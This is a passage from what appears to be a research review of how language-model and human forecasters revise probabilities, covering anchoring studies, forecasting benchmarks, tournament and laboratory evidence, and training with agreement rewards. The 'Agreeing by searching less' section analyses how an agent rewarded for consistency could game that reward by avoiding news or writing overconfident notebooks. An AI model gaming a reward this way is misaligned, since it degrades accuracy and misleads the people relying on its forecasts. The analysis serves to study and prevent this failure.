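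Seeing an earlier answer does not always raise confidence, either. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) asked three models a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate. From the first turn to the last, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3 points, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed. Each model answered only 15 questions in this part of the study, and the study's measure of calibration looks unreliable. When Gemini answered the same questions again in fresh conversations, its calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005, even though it had no access to its earlier attempts. The study is at most a hint that the direction of the effect varies between models.

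### Carrying a notebook between dates

Forecast-Dojo is the closest test, on real events, of what happens when a model can see its earlier forecast. Ye and colleagues ran 12 models on 230 events, with four runs per forecast date. In one version, the model started afresh on each date. In the other, it received a *belief notebook* it had written on the previous date, containing its last probabilities, a dated list of evidence and any open questions. They prompted the model to build on the notebook and revise it.

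Brier scores improved by similar amounts in both versions as events unfolded. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2, the average without the notebook fell from 0.670 in an event's first third to 0.606 in its last third. With the notebook, it fell from 0.671 to 0.612. The market's score fell from 0.597 to 0.438.

The notebook improved the overall Brier score for six of the 12 models and worsened it for the other six. Some of the improvements had little to do with better judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but it also produced far fewer unusable answers with the notebook, and unusable answers counted as uniform guesses. On forecasts where it gave a usable answer both with and without the notebook, the notebook made almost no difference to its score.

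Ye and colleagues compare accuracy and cost, not the size of revisions, so their mixed accuracy results don't show anchoring. A notebook can help by preserving evidence while lowering accuracy by displaying the old forecast. It can also introduce other errors, such as carrying forward a misread article.

Similar accuracy doesn't rule out anchoring either. The average score improved by 0.064 without the notebook and 0.059 with it, so the models with the notebook missed about 8% of the improvement. In the idealised derivation, a forecaster that makes a share k of each warranted revision misses (1 − k)² of the possible improvement. If the models without a notebook updated correctly and the notebook's only effect was anchoring, missing 8% would imply a k of about 0.72. The models could therefore leave out more than a quarter of each revision with hardly any effect on the score. The difference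 in scores could also be due to chance.

An experimenter could test this directly by raising only the probability recorded in the notebook, say by 20 points, and running the same date again. If the new forecast rose by 5 points, the old number would have a weight of a quarter. Some of that weight might be reasonable if the original forecast relied on evidence missing from the notebook. Deleting the number, or attributing it to another forecaster, would help separate anchoring from attachment to the model's own answer.

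The notebook's clearest benefit was lower cost. Among the five proprietary models, it reduced the cost of a forecast by 8% to 33%, with a median of 24%. Eleven of the 12 models made fewer research calls (searches, article retrievals and calculations). Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, went from 22.9 calls per forecast to 17.0. The savings were largest when little new evidence had appeared since the last forecast, which suggests the models were mostly avoiding repeated work.

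### Agreeing by searching less

An agent that chooses its own evidence can also agree with its earlier forecast by not finding news that would change it. This is an inference from how the reward works, since none of these experiments trained an agent on agreement and then measured its searches.

Suppose every question has an outcome, the weight on agreement is w, and the later search gets credit for the agreement reward. If the agent doesn't look for the inflation figures, it stays at 30%. It then agrees perfectly with its earlier forecast but gives up Var(q1) in expected Brier score. If it reads the figures and makes the best partial revision, k = 1/(1 + w), disagreement and lost accuracy together cost it w/(1 + w) × Var(q1). The benefit of reading is the difference:

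Var(q1) / (1 + w)

Without an agreement reward, reading the figures is worth 0.125 in the rate-cut question. With w = 1 it is worth 0.0625, and with w = 4 only 0.025. Reading still helps as long as outcomes count, so the agreement reward alone doesn't make the agent avoid news. But searching usually has some downside, such as the time it takes or a penalty for long answers. If that downside were equivalent to 0.05, the agent would search with w = 1 but not with w = 4. On questions without outcomes, reading is worth nothing, so any downside would stop the agent from searching.

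Giving the agreement reward only to the earlier forecast removes this incentive from the later search, but the incentive returns through the notebook. On the earlier date, the model writes a list of open questions there for its later self to pursue. If the whole earlier response is rewarded for agreement, training could favour notebooks that list fewer questions or sound more certain than the evidence justifies. The later forecast would then change less, even though the agreement reward was never applied to it directly.

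An agent that avoids news may still respond fully to everything it reads, so a second forecaster given the same articles would reach the same answer. The second forecaster has to do its own search to detect the avoidance.

Counting searches is a weaker check. Ye and colleagues found that, across 12 models, the improvement in a model's forecasts from the first date to the last had a correlation of 0.74 with the amount of new evidence it recorded in its notebook, 0.49 with the number of articles it retrieved, and 0.31 with the number of searches it ran. The models wrote the notebooks themselves, and evidence that every model missed doesn't appear in them. Even so, an agent could search as often as before while finding less that would change its forecast.

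## How far language models move when news arrives

A model can respond too little to news even when it can't see its earlier forecast. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025). The paper introduces EvolveCast, a benchmark that compares changes in a model's forecasts with changes in the human crowd's forecasts on the website Metaculus.

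The researchers used yes-or-no questions with at least 100 individual forecasts, all posted after October 2023. They took each comment on a question as a sign of fresh news, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-news pairs. Each model answered on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain), once with only the question, as of its opening date, and once with the article's headline text, as of the later date.

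The two answers came from separate prompts, so a weak response can't be due to copying a visible earlier number, as it can in the anchoring experiments.

Yuan and colleagues labelled every change as up, down or still, and counted how often the model's label matched the crowd's. They tested three models trained to reason before answering and an ordinary counterpart of each. They also gave the reasoning models all the news items up to that date instead of only the latest.

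| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Reasoning version, all news so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen 7B | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 8B | 22% | 34% | 30% |

Picking a label at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so no model did much better than chance and most did worse. A second measure, based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, gave scores of 21% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond far too little to new evidence.

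### Does low agreement mean under-updating?

EvolveCast's measures don't give a response fraction. Its labels don't include the size of a change, and the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's (0.023 to 0.027) could come from moving too little, too far or the wrong way. The models often moved when the crowd hadn't, and they also moved in the opposite direction to the crowd. On average they were further from the crowd after the news than before it, which would happen if the crowd moved away from a model that stayed put, but also if the model moved at random.

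The answer scale explains some of the disagreement. The threshold for a change was zero, so a crowd forecast that went from 62% to 63% counted as moving up. The model could only move in steps of about 10 points, so even a perfectly responsive model would often give the same answer twice and be marked wrong.

Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by asking only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged ("still"). The Llama reasoning model then matched the crowd 49% of the time, up from 34%. It could therefore often identify which way the forecast should move without changing its number suitably. In this format, the two larger models heavily favored "still".

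The crowd's change also covers the whole period since the question opened, while the model sees only one headline. If the crowd has risen 20 points over three months because of five reports, a model that reads only the fifth should usually move less. Giving the models all the news so far should have reduced this mismatch, but agreement with the crowd fell for the two larger models. With all the news, the Qwen 7B model, when asked only for a direction, wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd hadn't moved, compared with 221 when it saw one headline.

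Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, found that language models playing households and company executives gave each signal less weight when they received several at once. That can be sensible when the signals overlap, as news reports about the same event often do.

Yuan and colleagues also convert each crowd probability with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. A rise from 30% to 80% becomes a rise from 32% to 66%, so a model that matched the crowd's real forecasts exactly would seem to overreact. At low probabilities, the formula slightly enlarges changes instead. The paper also describes the crowd's figure as the probability of the correct outcome, whereas the model gives the probability of "yes". If the calculations followed that description, they would reverse the direction of the crowd's changes on every question that resolved "no", but they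 may have handled this correctly.

Finally, the models EvolveCast tested are small, and answers in an invalid format got the lowest possible score, which may have hurt the weaker models most. EvolveCast is good evidence that small models turn headlines into probabilities badly, but weaker evidence that they consistently change their forecasts too little. It provides little evidence about the large models people now use for forecasting.

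### Measurements on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated EvolveCast's measurement on the leading models of 2026. In the closest study, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 resolved questions from the prediction site Manifold. Each model forecast first with no evidence, then with neutral background, then with a short summary of facts, and finally with further facts and analysis.

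Another language model wrote the evidence. In one version it was told how the question had resolved and instructed not to reveal it, and in the other it wasn't told. Without evidence, the seven models gave the eventual outcome an average probability of 52%. With all the evidence, this rose to 69% when the writing model had been told the outcome but only 57% when it hadn't. An audit found explicit leaks in fewer than 2% of cases, so the writing model probably influenced the others mainly through its choice and presentation of facts. Jenkins and Cardei add that a model that hasn't been told the outcome may simply produce weaker evidence.

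A rise of 5 points sounds like under-updating, but it may not be. If the first forecast is correct and the forecaster makes a share k of each warranted revision, the average probability of the eventual outcome rises by

2k × Var(q1)

where q1 is the correct probability after the news. In the rate-cut question, this is 25 points for a correct forecaster and 5 points for a forecaster with k = 0.2. A correct forecaster with much weaker evidence would also gain only 5 points. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know how much the evidence was worth.

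The size of a change also depends on where the forecaster starts. A model that already assigns 90% to the right outcome can gain at most 10 percentage points. Jenkins and Cardei therefore recommend accounting for the starting forecast when comparing models. The average also combines movements toward and away from the eventual outcome. Only 34% of the individual sequences never moved away from it as evidence accumulated.

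*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis, one at a time. The model with the best Brier score did worse than two others on a measure of whether its updates were the right size.

Simulated worlds could provide the missing standard. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game that a computer can replay many times from the same position. The share of replays in which an event happens is close to its true probability. Measuring that share before and after a piece of news would give the warranted revision, and so k. The paper leaves both repeated replays and forecasts that change with new evidence to future work.

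### Caution near certainty

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news and the current market prices. In a subset of 100 events, most models gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts stayed well short of certainty even when market prices implied near-certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave probabilities closer to the market's.

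Caution of this kind pulls forecasts toward 50%, whereas stickiness pulls them toward the old forecast. A cautious forecaster that never goes above 90% or below 10% can still move from 30% to 80% when the inflation figures arrive in the rate-cut question, so its k is 1. Both habits leave the forecast too low when news makes an event nearly certain, but their effects differ when news undermines a confident forecast. If the correct probability falls from 95% to 45%, the cautious forecaster goes from 90% to 45%, while a sticky one with k = 0.5 goes from 95% to 70% and is now too confident.

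Yang and colleagues compared the levels of forecasts, not how much they were revised, and only for markets that resolved "yes". As with Nikulkov's scores for preferred answers, that selection makes even correct forecasts look too low. On the full set of 1,367 events, all five models the paper highlights were better calibrated than the market. GPT-5's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market, and their Brier scores were about the same.

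Another result is closer to evidence of a slow response. Some models beat the market when an event was far off, but the market improved faster as the event approached and was ahead in the last few hours. The models could see the latest price and match the market by repeating it, so they may have given too little weight to the news that the price reflected. But about three quarters of the events were in sports, where traders can watch a match live, and the models received only a summary of search results.

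### Agents that follow events for months

An agent that manages many questions can be sticky simply because it doesn't revisit them. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 330 questions about world events and replayed the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 one day at a time. The agents chose what to search for and which forecasts to revise.

In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the simulation, so k was zero for any news that arrived after they stopped looking. After Goel and colleagues added a prompt encouraging updates, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved substantially. GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates and did poorly.

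GPT 5.5, the best performer, often moved its forecasts in the same direction as the human crowd on Polymarket. On who would become Nepal's prime minister, it moved slightly later than the market. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to its news archive, which had no social media posts. It moved before the market on the Super Bowl and a Portuguese election, but did much worse than the market on the Grammys and a British by-election. These examples show that a current agent can make large, timely revisions, but there are too few of them to tell how often it does.

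Goel and colleagues also started several agents from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. By the end, all of them still scored worse than if they had made no forecasts, and the researchers describe them as anchored to the bad starting numbers. However, the agents had instructions not to forecast a question again from scratch without specific new evidence, and to skip questions that had none. An agent that followed these instructions would have left many of the bad forecasts alone. On the 46 questions that every agent revised at least once, scores improved quickly.

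Another comparison doesn't depend on that prompt. GPT 5.5 answered 24.8% of the questions correctly when it updated its forecasts throughout the simulation, and 31.2% when it researched each question afresh one day before resolution. Its old forecasts may have made it update too little, but in the simulation it also had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions. Its Brier-based score, which takes its probabilities into account, was not significantly better with the fresh start.

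Agents also changed their forecasts when they shouldn't have. When Goel and colleagues stopped adding news after the first day, GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident, until it scored worse than it would have by making no forecasts. This resembles the entrenchment that the Martingale Score detects, but over weeks instead of within one chain of reasoning. Agents without a memory sometimes moved too far toward a plausible but poorly supported answer after a search found weak or old evidence. Agents with a memory more often kept a reasonable earlier forecast.

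Large revisions also occur within a single research session. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) records the probabilities that DeepForecaster, a pair of 35-billion-parameter models, gave after each stretch of research. One question was whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a given week. DeepForecaster found a high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%. It then reasoned that the high might have come before the period that counted, and lowered its forecast to 58%, 47% and finally 45%. The stock didn't reach the target in time.

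Another question, which resolved yes, was whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The model started at 4% because the word is rare, then raised its forecast to 95% after learning that a central character was half leprechaun and seeing a high market price. By Bayes' rule, an update that large implies that the new information was about 450 times as likely to appear if the word would be said than if it wouldn't.

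Chai and colleagues chose these cases to show research correcting a mistake, so they aren't typical, and we can't tell from one outcome whether a revision was the right size. The averages are more mixed. For one version of DeepForecaster, the Brier score on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between the first and last recorded forecasts. The other version's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

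### Overreaction to weak news

Small models can also treat almost any relevant article as strong evidence. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 500 resolved questions, of which only 15% had resolved "yes". Without articles, Qwen2.5 7B gave "yes" an average probability of 33%. With genuine news articles, the average rose to 49%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. The articles contained useful information, since the model became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. But they also raised its forecasts in general, which hurt the score more than the better ranking helped it.

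Lu and Zhang also added five balanced articles on the topic of each question, which raised the average forecast by another 3 to 7 points, depending on the set-up. A prompt that stressed base rates, combined with stricter filtering of articles, lowered the average with genuine news from 49% to 39%, still far above 15%.

Evidence on stronger models is thinner. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, every model gave more weight than experts did to one indirect kind of genetic evidence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied a guaranteed-profit measure like that of Paleka and colleagues to forecasts of related stock-market events. Adding irrelevant details could increase the profit about tenfold. This shows that irrelevant text can make forecasts contradict each other, though not that it pushes them in a particular direction.

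A general push toward "yes" harms one-way agreement training more than overreaction in both directions does, because the overreactions can still average out to the correct earlier forecast. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, one-way training would pull the average forecast made without articles from 33% toward 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. If the forecaster were a lookup table, two-way training without outcomes would bring both averages to about 41%, so the forecasts would agree but the earlier ones would be worse than before.

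## Human forecasters, in tournaments and where consistency is rewarded

Some people revise forecasts in contests that reward accuracy, and others do so in jobs where changing their minds can damage their credibility. Those jobs are the closest human parallel to an agreement reward.

### What accurate forecasters do

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied forecasters from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The data cover four seasons and more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. Forecasters could revise whenever they liked. Each day's score used their latest forecast, so an outdated forecast kept hurting their scores until they changed it. They received gift vouchers that didn't depend on accuracy, but the project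 published a leaderboard and named the top 2% each season "superforecasters".

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved, and how often they re-entered the old number. In their example, a forecaster enters 25%, 25% again, 45%, and finally 9%. This counts as three forecasts because the second 25% repeats the first. One of the four entries is a restatement, and the average revision is (20 + 36)/2 = 28 points.

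The main analysis covers 515 people who had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. On average, they made two forecasts per question and changed a forecast by 20 points when they revised it. Restatements made up 19% of their entries. Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions couldn't create a link between the two.

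The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is low or high in one habit and average in the others. Brier scores run from 0 (best) to 2, and someone average in everything would score 0.36.

| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Size of revisions | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
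| Restatements | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, and they seldom repeated an earlier forecast. Superforecasters revised even more often and by even smaller amounts, averaging 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per revision.

That isn't an argument for stickiness, because the size of a revision is different from the response fraction, k. Suppose five reports each warrant a rise of 10 points, taking the correct probability from 30% to 80%. A forecaster who reads each report as it comes out makes five 10-point revisions, while one who reads them all at the end makes a single 50-point revision. Both have a k of 1 on the dates they forecast, but the first has a much better forecast in between.

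Atanasov and colleagues split people at the median by how often they revised their forecasts and by how large their revisions were. Those who made small, frequent revisions scored best, at 0.292 (lower is better). Those who made large, frequent revisions scored 0.374, those who made small, infrequent revisions scored 0.394, and those who made large, infrequent revisions scored 0.432.

### Which way the cause runs

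Forecasters who revised in small steps tended to make more accurate first forecasts, but they had lost most of that lead by their last forecast on a question. Those who revised often started out no more accurate than others, but how often someone revised was the best predictor of an accurate last forecast.

This suggests that small revisions are more a result of good forecasts than a cause of them. If the right probability falls from 10% to 5%, a forecaster who started at 10% has to move 5 points, while one who started at 50% has to move 45.

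Atanasov and colleagues tested how smaller or larger revisions would have affected accuracy by shrinking or stretching everyone's revisions by up to 30% and rescoring the last forecasts. Shrinking made the scores up to 4% worse, while stretching by 20% to 30% improved them by 0.3% on average. Larger revisions would have helped 65% of the forecasters, and smaller ones 25%. Even the forecasters who updated in small steps would have scored 0.7% better with larger ones.

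The median forecaster would have done best with revisions 10% larger. Taken at face value, that implies a k of about 1/1.1, or 0.91. This estimate is rough because the calculation scores only last forecasts and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%.

Training provides some experimental evidence that smaller revisions improve accuracy. The project randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour's course on using base rates, combining sources and updating. The course gave no general advice to make small revisions. People who took it were 8% to 10% more accurate, and their revisions averaged 19 points instead of 22. They also made 2.2 forecasts per question instead of 1.9, though that difference could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of training's effect on accuracy, and conclude that they helped to cause the improvement.

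The random assignment shows that training improved accuracy and reduced the size of revisions. It doesn't show that smaller revisions caused the better accuracy, because nobody was randomly assigned to make small revisions. If the training taught people to start from a sensible base rate, better first forecasts would explain both results. The resizing exercise supports this reading, because shrinking revisions without improving anything else made forecasts worse.

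The choice of questions may also have favoured forecasters who revise little. Of the questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended without a change. When Atanasov and colleagues separately analysed questions that had a deadline and ended in no change, small revisions clearly predicted accuracy. On the remaining questions, the link was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, although far fewer people had answered enough of them to be included.

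Atanasov and colleagues also applied Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, which compares how much forecasts move with how much uncertainty they started with. Movement exceeded uncertainty by 0.006 for people who made small revisions and by 0.074 for people who made large ones. Excess movement normally indicates overreaction, so the result seems to contradict the resizing exercise.

Poor first forecasts could produce the same result. A random error with variance v in the first forecast, later corrected, raises the test's result by 2v. A typical error of 19 points would add 2 × 0.19² = 0.072. That is almost the whole excess for people with large revisions, and it would appear even if they responded perfectly to news. A forecaster who starts with errors of that size and closes only nine tenths of the gap to the right answer at each revision moves too little each time but too much in total.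 So the tournament forecasters may have been slightly sticky despite the excess movement.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Nobody can calculate the correct probability for a question about world politics, but experimenters can calculate it for a question about cards. Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks at random. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had the reverse proportion. The participants saw one card and stated the probability that it came from each deck. If 55% of the cards in the first deck are spades, a spade is weak evidence for that deck, and the correct probability is 55%. If 90% are spades, the correct probability is 90%.

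Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, people treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. Augenblick and colleagues measure strength by how far the evidence should move the logarithm of the odds, and they fit this curve to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Converting the curve back into probabilities gives:

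| Right answer after one card | Answer on the fitted curve | k |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.83 |

In the rate-cut question, the same curve would move a forecaster from 30% to about 68% when the inflation figures warrant 80%, which is a k of 0.77.

These results help explain why laboratory studies had mostly found underreaction. The comparable earlier experiments used only evidence that pointed the right way at least 60% of the time, so they left out the range where people overreact. A follow-up with another 500 people found the same pattern when the first deck had a one-in-three or one-in-four chance of being picked.

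Because card problems resemble a maths test, Augenblick and colleagues also tested forecasts of basketball games. They gave 500 fans the score, the time left, the team in possession and a win probability calculated from past games. The fans then learned whether a team had scored or missed, and gave a new probability. A basket should change the win probability only a little in the first quarter but a great deal near the end of the fourth. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it.

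Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people can easily tell which way the news points but not how strong it is. They therefore lean toward a middling guess, which is too high for weak news and too low for strong news. The pattern was weaker among people who had practised the task more or scored higher on a test of careful reasoning, which fits this explanation. But the explanation covers only news that people notice and understand, so people can still underreact to weak news by ignoring it, as when someone disregards a minor report.

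They found the same reversal in market prices, using the movement test. They examined more than 5 million transactions on the betting exchange Betfair, covering about 260,000 matches in five sports. Early in a match, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, roughly as if they had risen 3 points and fallen back without any new information. Toward the end they moved too little. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry, then too little. Movement over an option's whole life was too high, so a single total would have hidden the underreaction at the end. A market price combines the views of many traders, though, and doesn't show how any one of them updates.

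The tournament forecasters' slight underreaction may seem at odds with this, since political news often arrives in small pieces. They may have underreacted because they made only about two forecasts per question, while the median question stayed open for 81 days. A forecaster who revises after several weeks of small reports is responding to fairly strong evidence in total.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko regressed the errors in US professional forecasters' average inflation forecast on its revisions and found a slope of about 1.2. For a single forecaster, that slope would mean a k of about 0.45. But an average can be sticky even when the individual forecasts aren't, and Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters typically overreact.

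Whether people update too much or too little also depends on what they are forecasting. Studies that Augenblick and colleagues cite find that people overreact less to shocks whose effects last longer. For short-term interest rates, where a change tends to persist, forecasters underreact. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that a lasting shock is strong evidence about the future, so people again update too little.

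### Hurricane forecasts that must not jump

A large change in a storm's predicted track can damage the credibility of forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, especially if the next forecast goes back to the old track, a reversal they call "windshield wipering". So they deliberately treat the last official forecast as a strong constraint and normally change it in small steps. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) describes continuity from one forecast to the next as a requirement alongside accuracy.

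Suppose the computer models move a storm's expected landfall 100 miles east, and a forecaster issues a new forecast every six hours, each closing 40% of the remaining gap. If the models are right and don't change again, the official forecast is off by 60 miles after the first update, 36 after the second and still 22 after the third, which comes twelve hours after the first. But if the models return to the original landfall on their next run, the official forecast will have moved 40 miles east and then 16 miles back, while a forecast that followed the models would have moved 100 miles each way.

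This caution isn't necessarily underreaction, because model runs are noisy and a forecaster who discounts noise should adopt only part of each change between runs. Zelinsky and colleagues report that the official forecasts match or beat the best computer models on both accuracy and consistency between runs. This shows that forecasts can be both consistent and accurate, but not that small steps improve accuracy. The forecasters also combine several models and add their own experience, which could more than make up for a slow response.

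The correlation between successive revisions would help distinguish the two explanations. An eastward shift should predict another only if the forecasters make part of each warranted change at first and the rest later.

### Reputation

Hurricane forecasters can serve the public by revising their forecasts cautiously, since evacuations are expensive to reverse. Other experts may limit their revisions mainly to protect their own reputations, which is how Scotese explained forecast smoothing at the Federal Reserve.

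Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, show that the wish for a good reputation can cause overreaction at first and stickiness later. In their model, managers want to be seen as fast learners. Early in a career, a manager exaggerates the importance of new private information, because a bold move suggests good information. Later, a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions were wrong, so the manager responds too little to new information.

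In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) used forecasts of US Treasury bill rates to test whether weak forecasters copy the revision patterns of good ones. They might do so because clients can watch a forecaster's revisions before they know the outcome. If they did, forecasts should be biased toward the habits of accurate forecasters. Ehrbeck and Waldmann instead found biases typical of forecasters with large errors. The data therefore fit ordinary misjudgment better than strategy, and a professional who updates too little isn't necessarily protecting a reputation.

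Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, set out how the motive could make someone ignore evidence altogether. In their model, some people know the right answer and never change it. The others have only imperfect hints. An audience that sees someone switch answers therefore concludes that the person didn't know. Let α be the share of people who know, β the value of seeming to know (where being right is worth 1), and l the probability that the old answer is right once a second hint has contradicted the first. A person who doesn't know keeps the old answer if

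αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

Suppose half of the people know the answer, the first hint is right 60% of the time, and the hint that contradicts it is right 80% of the time. Then l is 0.27, and anyone with a β of at least 0.91 keeps the old answer, although it is probably wrong. If the second hint is right 95% of the time, only people with a β of at least 1.7 keep the old answer. A person with a β of 1 would therefore ignore the 80% hint but follow the 95% one. The choice in this model is all or nothing, whereas a penalty on squared gaps shrinks every revision by the same proportion.

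### Paying people to look consistent

Falk and Zimmermann tested the motive using a task with a known answer. Participants saw a 1,966-letter text for a minute and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared. They then did the same with a second text, which they knew contained the same number of e's. The answer was 233 both times. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

In one version, 64 participants could also be hired for a third task. Another participant, playing the employer, chose between two candidates after seeing only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were. Being chosen was worth €10, and the employer earned more if the chosen candidate did well. Another 72 participants made the two estimates with no employer involved.

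Three quarters of the employers picked the person whose two estimates were closer together. The participants evidently expected this. Their first and second estimates differed by 17.3 on average when there was an employer and by 53.8 when there was not. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.94 with an employer and 0.37 without.

The employers were looking for consistency, which is normally informative. Without an employer, people with smaller gaps between their estimates were also more accurate. When consistency could get someone hired, that link disappeared, because people who were bad at the task could easily repeat their first number. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), the published paper on this question, also reports that consistency is associated with skill and that people act consistently because others value it.

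Atanasov and colleagues suggest that frequent, small revisions could help organisations identify good forecasters who don't yet have a track record. But if an organisation announced that it was selecting people this way, weak forecasters could produce small revisions by ignoring news.

The letter-counting experiment closely resembles an agreement reward, since people gained from a small gap between their two answers and controlled the second one. The second text was new evidence about the same number, so someone with a poor first estimate had reason to change it. People's answers differed much less when they had a chance of being hired, but some of the movement this removed was probably noise. The experiment doesn't show how much each person should have revised given their evidence, so it can't be used to calculate k.

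People also don't always admire consistency. If skilled people learn faster than others, a change of mind can be a sign of skill. Falk and Zimmermann note that when circumstances have clearly changed, sticking to an old view can look rigid or even stupid, and that politicians therefore take care to explain why they changed their minds. An audience that knows the news behind a revision can excuse it, but an agreement reward calculated only from the two forecasts penalises a 50-point revision equally whether a decisive report or a whim caused it.

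### Holding to a first answer without a reward

In another experiment, which did include new evidence, Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 people to estimate how many peas were in a bowl that held 3,000, and paid them only for the accuracy of their final answer. About half wrote down a first estimate, which the experimenter recorded. The others looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615 and gave a final answer.

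The earlier group's average, 2,615 peas, was useful information. Of the 28 people who had written an estimate, 23 would have done at least as well by replacing it with that average, but many hardly changed their estimates. On average, the final answers of those 28 people were 464 peas further from 2,615 than the answers of people who hadn't written anything, and 512 further from the truth. Only 28% of them ended within 300 peas of 2,615, compared with 54% of the others. The sample is small, and the evidence for the difference in distance from 2,615 ranges from borderline to fairly strong depending on the statistical test.

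A first answer can have this effect even when no money is at stake and the person has given it little thought. In a third experiment, a questionnaire asked half of 64 participants how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity. They said €4.27 on average. Later, all 64 received a real €15 and chose how much to donate. Those who had answered the question gave €5.38 on average, and the others gave €7.63. Almost two thirds of the people who had named an amount gave exactly that amount. Because a donation is a choice rather than a forecast, there is no correct answer to compare it with.

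The result with the peas has several possible explanations. Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 paper emphasises reputation, because anyone who changed a recorded estimate would reveal to the experimenter that the first one was unreliable. Their later paper, *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), again finds that writing down a first estimate makes final beliefs less accurate, but attributes this to an internal desire to be consistent. Anchoring might also contribute, since people who wrote down an estimate had an exact number in front of them, while the others may have had only a vague impression.

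Extra effort is a less likely explanation. If people who had to commit themselves had trusted their own estimates more because they looked at the bowl more carefully, their final answers should have been more accurate, but they were less accurate.

If an audience causes the effect in people, a language model that can see its old forecast might not show it when nothing rewards the model for looking reliable. Attachment to one's own answer is harder to rule out in such a model, because Gemma showed something like it in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

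## Training designs that keep forecasts responsive

A forecaster can update too little because the agreement reward also influences its later forecasts, because it can see its earlier forecast, because some of its forecasts are never checked against outcomes, or because it misjudges evidence. No single change to training fixes all four problems. Researchers have tested how several partial remedies affect accuracy, but apparently never in combination with a reward for agreement between forecasts made on different dates.

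### One-way training

The most direct remedy is to let agreement change only the earlier forecast. A stop-gradient on the later forecast does this, as does giving the agreement reward only to the earlier answer, dated 1 March, in reinforcement learning. This is simple when each dated forecast has its own reward. *AlphaBet* rewards each forecast separately, with no credit passing between dates, although it rewards accuracy rather than agreement.

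A stricter version uses a frozen copy of the model, saved before agreement training, as the later forecaster. The copy reads the news up to 10 March and gives a probability, and the model in training gets a higher reward the closer its 1 March answer is to that probability. This target stays fixed as the model learns, whereas a stop-gradient target shifts whenever the shared weights change. But training on the 1 March answers also changes the weights that produce the model's own 10 March answers, so those can still drift unless they are also trained on outcomes.

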